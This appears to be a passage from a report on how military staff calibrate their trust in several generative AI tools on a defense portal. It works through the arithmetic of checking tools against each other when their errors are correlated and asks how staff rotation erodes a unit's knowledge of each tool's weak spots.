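It is sometimes reasonable for distrust of one tool to spread to another. A plane whose oxygen masks drop for no reason may be badly maintained, and two tools on one portal might search the same faulty collection of documents. The spread was less reasonable in the gauge experiments, because participants could watch each aid perform.

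The evidence is mixed. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) cites early studies of a simulated pasteurization plant in which people lost trust in a failing subsystem but not in the others. In the paper's own experiment, 82 students used voice assistants to set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house. The assistants worked perfectly at first, then became only 60% reliable in one room. Students' trust changed for every room when one voice served all four, but fell only for the faulty room when each room had its own voice and name.

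But students in both groups reduced their use of automation only in the room where it had failed, even when their trust in the automation in other rooms had changed. A headquarters that surveyed its staff's trust in each model could therefore find distrust across the whole system that has little effect on their work.

### Unfair distrust and borrowed trust

The closest evidence on unrelated AI systems comes from a study by Richardson and others, as summarized by Biswas and colleagues. People used several algorithms on prediction tasks, and when one performed poorly, they became less willing to use unrelated ones. Richardson and others call this the "one bad apple" effect and attribute it to people's belief in how well humans and AI can work together in general, which one bad experience seems to damage.

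In that case, an invented source in a Grok answer might make the planning officer less willing to use Gemini too. If Gemini is the better tool for the job, she would lose its help because of Grok's mistake.

Trust could also spread from one tool to another. As the section on transfer described, people carry both favorable and unfavorable beliefs about a single assistant from one task to the next. The experiments with several tools mostly tested whether one tool's failure lowers trust in the others, so there is less evidence that one tool's success makes people overrate another. But a shared portal gives people reasons to make that mistake. The department introduced Gemini as a tool that checks its answers against Google Search, and said this greatly reduces false output. An officer could easily assume that every tool on the portal works the same way. She could also take the department's clearance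 as a sign of accuracy, although the clearance concerns data protection.

Unfair distrust of a good tool is probably less dangerous for a headquarters than unearned trust in a bad one, because the officer loses time instead of putting the tool's errors into orders. It is also easier to detect, since it would show up in usage figures.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than it looks

An officer with several AI tools can check one against another, for example by asking two of them whether a bridge will carry a loaded fuel truck and seeing whether they agree.

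Suppose two AI tools are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). They therefore agree on 82 questions out of 100, and the shared answer is right on 81 of those 82, or 98.8%, which looks accurate enough to skip checking it.

The result depends on independence. If w is the share of questions on which both tools are wrong, then:

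share of agreed answers that are right = (0.8 + w) ÷ (0.8 + 2w)

| Both tools wrong | Tools agree | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 98.8% |
| 3% | 86% | 96.5% |
| 6% | 92% | 93.5% |
| 8% | 96% | 91.7% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 90.0% |

If both are wrong together on 6% of questions, an agreed answer has a 6.5% chance of being wrong instead of 1.2%. The middle column can mislead, because tools that share more errors also agree more often. Two tools that provide almost no independent check on each other will therefore seem to confirm nearly every answer.

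A third tool may add little. Suppose it is also right 90% of the time, each pair of tools is wrong together on 6% of questions, and all three are wrong on 5%. When all three agree, they are right 94.3% of the time, less than one percentage point above the figure for two tools that agree.

The tools are likely to share errors for several reasons. Developers train their models on much of the same public text. The officer gives each tool the same documents, so a report planted by the enemy can mislead all of them, much as one source of interference may have produced the two matching Patriot reports. She also asks each tool the same question, and if it contains a false assumption, each may answer as if the assumption were true.

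It is not known how often the three tools on GenAI.mil get the same staff tasks wrong. Two 2026 studies of model updates, one by Sheng and Lu and one by Yu and colleagues, allow a rough estimate for successive versions from one developer, which are more closely related than the three tools. The table shows what share of the newer model's errors were on cases the older model also got wrong.

| Models and task | Errors shared with the older model | Share expected if errors were independent |
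|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, school mathematics | About 64% | About 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, relevance grades, simple prompt | About 95% | About 52% |
| GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini, relevance grades, simple prompt | About 55% | About 42% |

The Qwen models are the best match for the worked example, because both were right at least nine times in ten. They shared somewhat more of their errors than the 6% row assumes. Rival developers' models may share fewer, so the row is better read as a warning than as a forecast for Gemini and ChatGPT. The two Gemini versions made nearly all their errors on the same cases, which suggests that consulting a second version of the same product is often close to useless. The GPT models' errors overlapped much less, so models from the same brand don't always fail on the same cases.

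Agreement between tools is stronger evidence that an answer is right when a question has many possible wrong answers. Two tools that both get a fuel total wrong will often give different totals, which exposes the error. If both tools are wrong at once on 6% of questions but give the same wrong answer on only half of those, an agreed answer is right 96.6% of the time. The relevance grades in the table are an example, since two models can both choose the wrong grade and still disagree.

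Disagreement between the tools is much more useful to her than agreement. In the 6% case, the tools disagree on eight questions out of 100, and the tool she normally uses is wrong on four of those. Checking all eight finds one error for every two checks, compared with one for every ten if she checked that tool's answers at random. The 92 agreed answers still contain six errors, so she still has to check the important ones.

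Having several tools also makes it easier to find one that agrees with her. Suppose she wrongly believes that the bridge will hold. A single tool would agree 10% of the time. If she tries up to three tools until one agrees, her chance of finding agreement is 17% with the shared errors above and 27% if the errors are independent. Independent errors therefore make this problem worse, even though they make agreement between tools more valuable. A simple rule would be to record every tool's answer, including the ones she didn't like.

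### When the interface hides which model answered

An officer can apply what she has learned about a tool only if she knows she is using it, and the product name is not a reliable way to tell. In April the department added two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, so "Gemini" on the portal can mean more than one model (Salcedo, 2026, *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*). Grok has auto, fast and expert reasoning modes, and in auto the software presumably chooses the mode. By July, users had also built more than 100,000 custom agents on the portal (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), and an officer who borrows a colleague's agent may not know which model it uses.

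Suppose a service switches automatically between a fast model that gets 10% of answers wrong and a slower one that gets 2% wrong. If it sends half of a user's requests to each, 6% of the answers she gets will be wrong. If it sends nine out of ten to the fast model during a busy week, the error rate rises to 9.2%, although neither model has changed. She couldn't learn this from a version number, and an evaluation of either model would still be accurate.

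She can no longer make much use of what she learned about the fast model's weak spots, because she can't tell which answers it applies to. She may also blame the slower model for the fast one's errors. The experiment with the lights supports this, at least for attitudes, since students separated a faulty assistant from the others only when each had its own voice. Different appearances may not be enough. Lopez and colleagues describe a study with four drones that differed in color, size and wing shape, in which one unreliable drone still affected how people treated the rest.

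Automatic switching can still be useful if it sends hard questions to the better model. The portal could keep switching automatically and show the model and mode next to each answer. That label should also stay with the text when she pastes it into a staff product, because the colleague who checks the product won't have seen the original screen.

### Separate lessons or one routine

A headquarters could teach the weak spots of each tool separately, or teach one checking routine for all of them. A single model presents a similar choice, but several tools multiply the work. If each of three tools changes twice a year, trainers have to write six notes a year. If all three changed as often as Gemini Flash, trainers would have to write about 31, and each note would have to cover several kinds of staff work.

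Separate lessons for each tool can save a lot of checking while they are accurate. Suppose an officer handles 100 answers from each of two tools. One tool gets 2% wrong and the other 10%. She has time for 60 checks, picks answers at random and recognizes every error she sees.

| How she divides 60 checks | Errors found out of 12 | Errors found if updates swap the two error rates |
|---|---|---|
| 30 for each tool | 3.6 | 3.6 |
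| All 60 for the tool she believes is weaker | 6 | 1.2 |

Concentrating on the tool she thinks is weaker helps as long as she is more likely than not to be right. That condition is easy to meet just after a test but harder six months later. She also has to act on what she knows, and the gauge experiments suggest that she would do so only partly. Participants in those experiments had a much easier lesson to learn, because each aid had a single reliability figure. A language model's reliability differs from task to task, so with three tools and five kinds of staff product she would have 15 combinations to remember.

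An officer who uses several AI tools can follow the same checking routine for all of them, such as opening the source of every critical figure. This leaves her less to remember and still works when the interface hides which model she is using. She can also add a rule to check more when the tools disagree. But the routine doesn't help her choose a tool, and using one that makes fewer errors saves more work than checking a bad one well.

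It is therefore probably better to teach everyone the common routine and have the headquarters choose a main tool for each product. For movement tables, for example, trainers could test all three tools on old tables with known answers, choose one, and write a note on only that tool's weak spots. There would be five notes instead of 15, and most officers would need only the one or two for the products they make. They would use a second tool for comparison, preferably one from another developer that made different errors in the test.

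This arrangement would leave staff unprepared if the department removed their main tool, as it did with Claude. Using the second tool for an occasional product would help them prepare, and would show whether that tool had become the better choice.

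## Staff rotation and the loss of unit knowledge about AI tools

A headquarters can lose its knowledge of an AI tool even if nobody forgets anything. A planning officer may learn during her tour that the model merges enemy units with similar names. She tells two colleagues, and everyone else knows to show her any summary that looks odd. Once she and those two colleagues have left, the remaining staff have to discover the fault again. Refresher courses won't help, because her successor never knew about the fault.

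### Knowing whom to ask

A group's shared knowledge of "who knows what" is called transactive memory (Argote and Ren, 2012). It saves a staff a lot of effort, because one officer can learn a tool's weak spots and the others only have to remember to ask her. *An Initial Dynamic Model of Transactive Memory Systems* (Anderson and Lewis, 2005) models how a group's knowledge loses value when people leave and when what the group knows becomes obsolete, and AI tools expose a staff to both kinds of loss.

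In *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, Argote, Aven and Kush (2018) tested the effect of turnover in 109 four-person groups recruited at an American university. Each group built a small program that sorted news items, and each member had special information about a different part of it. After half an hour of practice, the researchers replaced one member in some groups. The newcomer got the same training and special information as the person they replaced. In some groups everyone could message everyone else, while in others all messages went through one central member. Afterwards, the researchers measured each group's transactive memory with a 15-item questionnaire.

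| Communication | Score with no change of members | Score after one replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with everyone | 55.1 | 52.4 |
| Only through a central member | 50.9 | 52.9 |

The drop in the first row is about half a standard deviation, but the statistical evidence for it alone is weak. The two kinds of group did respond to turnover in statistically different ways. The difference also appeared in their errors, which averaged two per group. Replacing a member added about 0.7 errors where everyone could talk to everyone, and removed about 1.6 where messages went through a central member. Argote and colleagues think that members who talk freely divide the work to suit each other, in ways a newcomer can't see. With a central member, the newcomer knew where to send information and also received a larger share of the group's messages.

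The newcomers had missed the practice session, so inexperience may explain some of the harm in the first kind of group. The students also worked together for only about an hour, on a task that involved no AI advice.

Gradual turnover may be especially disruptive. Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, found that groups with one new member did worse than both groups that kept all their members and groups that replaced them all. The remaining members tended to ignore the newcomer's contributions and expected her to fill her predecessor's role. A headquarters could hardly replace its whole staff at once, though, because nobody would then know its tools or plans.

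### How quickly a staff turns over

US orders to a joint post, where officers from different services work together, must run for at least 24 months, according to MyNavyHR's *Joint Tour Lengths*. Officers earn full credit after 22 months and a day.

If a staff of 24 people serves 24-month tours with evenly spaced arrivals, one person leaves each month, or half the staff each year. With 36-month tours, a third would leave each year.

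Rotation reduces transactive memory more than these figures indicate, because this kind of memory depends on pairs of people. The 24 officers form 276 pairs, and after a year both members remain in only 66 of them (24%). If only one randomly chosen person knows about a fault, the headquarters has a 50% chance of losing that knowledge within a year. If three people know, the chance falls to 11%, but after two years all three will have left.

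Replacing the model also limits how much experience a staff can build up. If each version lasts longer than six months, the average share of the staff who have used the current one for at least six months is:

share = (1 − 6 ÷ months between versions) × (1 − 6 ÷ months in a tour)

The first factor is the share of time during which the current version is at least six months old. The second is the share of staff who have been in their posts for at least six months. The formula doesn't account for experience from earlier posts.

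| Time between versions | 24-month tours | 36-month tours |
|---|---|---|
| Six months or less | 0% | 0% |
| Nine months | 25% | 28% |
| One year | 38% | 42% |
| Two years | 56% | 63% |

If versions kept changing every five weeks, as Gemini Flash's did, nobody would reach six months with one version. Even without version changes, nobody could have used ChatGPT or Grok on GenAI.mil for six months by early December, because both arrived at the end of August.

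When a new version arrives every year, lengthening tours from two years to three adds only four percentage points, while keeping each version for two years adds 19. Frequent updates are therefore a bigger obstacle than rotation to knowing a particular version. Rotation does more damage to knowledge that would outlast an update, such as which document collection contains outdated maps, or which engineer can tell whether the model's answer about a bridge is plausible.

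### What reaches the successor

No public study appears to have recorded what staff officers tell their successors about AI tools. A handover presumably covers unfinished tasks, contacts and where to find files. The outgoing officer will mention a model's weakness only if she thinks of it or if a rule or form prompts her to.

The closest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions*, a January 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It describes a model that FEMA, the US disaster agency, used to find damage in images. Staff noticed that the model was poor at distinguishing between types of dwellings and told the supplier, but didn't document the problem. FEMA then kept the supplier for another 12 months, and GAO warned that staff elsewhere in the country might not benefit from what their colleagues had learned.

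Officials from the defense department and three other agencies told GAO that they did not systematically record lessons from buying AI, because their policies didn't require it. The defense department agreed to change this, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. These findings concern purchasing, so they don't show what individual headquarters write down about the tools they use.

The department has been planning a shared record of AI failures for years. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong* reported in November 2023 that a new toolkit listed an "AI Incident Repository", which staff could not yet use. There is no public sign that it has opened. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) found that a branch of the department's AI office "plans to" gather and share lessons across the department. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to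 keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use had filled only three of its 10 positions by February. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month.

Outside the department, Carnegie Mellon University's slides *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) propose a mandatory federal repository and suggest linking incident reports to registries of AI systems so that people can trace a system's history.

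British policy comes closer to requiring a handover. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) says that models must come with enough information for people to understand the risks of using them, which should include known errors and weaknesses. Anyone responsible for the risk of reusing a model must first make sure they have such information. The directive also requires that a model's performance be monitored in use. But a developer's list of weaknesses won't include those a headquarters has recently discovered unless someone adds them.

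Britain also has general rules for learning from accidents in the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 10* (2026), which covers how defense organizations report, record and investigate "safety occurrences", including near misses. An AI error that sent a convoy onto an unsafe bridge would presumably qualify, but a wrong unit name that an officer corrected at her desk probably would not.

NATO's review board for data and AI was developing a certification standard for responsible AI when the British directive appeared. Certification would not pass on what an officer's predecessor had learned. Neither the US armed forces, the British armed forces nor NATO seems to have published a shared log of AI failures for staff users, though such logs may exist on internal networks.

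### What a written log can do

The FEMA case suggests that some losses of knowledge are easy to prevent. A note such as "The model confuses types of dwellings" takes seconds to write, and the main obstacle was that nobody was required to write it.

Some knowledge about an AI tool is hard to put into words. After a year with a model, a planning officer may sense that a summary is too tidy for the reports behind it. A note telling her successor to beware of tidy summaries would be nearly useless. She could instead save the original reports, the model's summary and her correction, so that her successor can practice correcting the summary before seeing her version.

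Logs also go out of date. Suppose each of the 24 officers finds one error every ten weeks, as in the earlier example of a model that gets one answer in 200 wrong. Together they would log about 125 errors a year. If a new version arrived every five weeks, at most about 12 of those entries would concern the current one. Reading the whole log at a minute an entry would take about two hours, most of it spent on versions no longer in use. It is unknown how many officers would read it, but people can overlook even one short written procedure, as the airline crew that ignored the warning horn did.

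Version numbers and dates make this problem manageable. After each update, software can rerun the saved cases and archive those the new version gets right. In the 1,000-case example, a complete log of the old model's 100 errors would shrink to 14.

However, those 14 would give a false picture of the new version, which also makes 36 errors in cases the old one got right. Nobody would have logged those cases as failures, so rerunning the log can't reveal these negative flips. To find them, a headquarters has to save correct answers too. A log also contains only the errors people caught, so a month without entries could mean the tool has improved or the staff have stopped checking.

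### When newcomers are an advantage

Turnover also removes outdated beliefs, because a newcomer may have no trust cues from the old version to unlearn.

Some studies have found that groups benefit from changes in membership. *Membership Matters* (Arrow and McGrath, 1993) followed 22 groups of three to five people and found that those with a temporary guest, or spontaneous changes such as absences, performed better. But a guest or an absence disrupts a group less than a permanent departure does. Argote and colleagues also cite a 1966 study in which groups of scientists performed better after turnover. They say such benefits are most likely in creative work, but catching a wrong fuel figure is a different kind of task.

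For AI tools, the advantage of replacing experienced staff is probably small after an ordinary update. In the 1,000-case example, an experienced officer who checks the old weak spots still catches 14 errors, while a newcomer who makes the same number of checks at random catches about five. The newcomer would do better only if almost all the errors had moved away from the old weak spots, which is more likely after a change of supplier. Many newcomers will also bring trust cues from another headquarters, perhaps learned on an older version, because most of the department's workforce already uses GenAI.mil.

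A headquarters can learn from a newcomer if its experienced staff listen to her. In her first week, she and an experienced colleague could separately judge the same 40 answers from the current version of the AI tool, half of them wrong. If she catches errors that he accepted, they can discuss why he trusted those answers and whether his reason still holds.

### A custodian, a log or an overlap

A headquarters could name a custodian for each tool, keep a dated log of failures, or have incoming and outgoing officers work together for a few hours. The table gives rough estimates of the time each option would take the staff of 24 per year, assuming that the custodian's work takes an hour a week, each log entry takes five minutes, and each of 12 handovers takes two people half a day.

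| Remedy | What it preserves best | Main weakness | Staff time per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian | Knowledge of whom to ask | The custodian also leaves | About 50 hours |
| Dated log | Specific errors | It goes stale and omits errors nobody caught | About 10 hours |
| Half-day overlap | Judgment that is hard to write down | It also passes on bad habits | About 96 hours |

The group experiment gives some support for having a custodian. After a member was replaced, groups with a central member made about 1.6 fewer errors than groups in which everyone could talk to everyone. But their transactive memory was hardly stronger, and when membership was stable it was clearly weaker. A custodian should therefore be an extra person to ask, and officers should still discuss the tool's errors among themselves.

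The custodian has to work close to the people who use the tool. Each major organization in the British defense ministry has a senior officer responsible for ethical AI, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. But an officer that senior is unlikely to know that one headquarters' model merges units with similar names.

A period when the outgoing and incoming officers work together can preserve judgment, but an outgoing officer who has stopped opening sources will teach her successor to skip them too. The two should therefore work through saved cases with known answers as well as the week's live products. The outgoing officer should also introduce her successor to the people who used to bring her their doubts. In the experiment, groups that talked freely still seemed to lose some of their transactive memory (their shared knowledge of who knows what),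 even though newcomers had all their predecessors' special information.

Nobody appears to have tested these remedies on a military staff that uses AI. The log needs the fewest resources, but someone has to rerun the cases and remove old entries, so it makes sense to appoint the custodian first. A deputy who arrives 12 months later can take over when the custodian leaves, and a new deputy can then start. If a headquarters can't staff 12 overlaps a year, it could keep only the one between custodian and deputy. A civilian who stays for many years could also do the job if she keeps testing her own trust cues against each new version.
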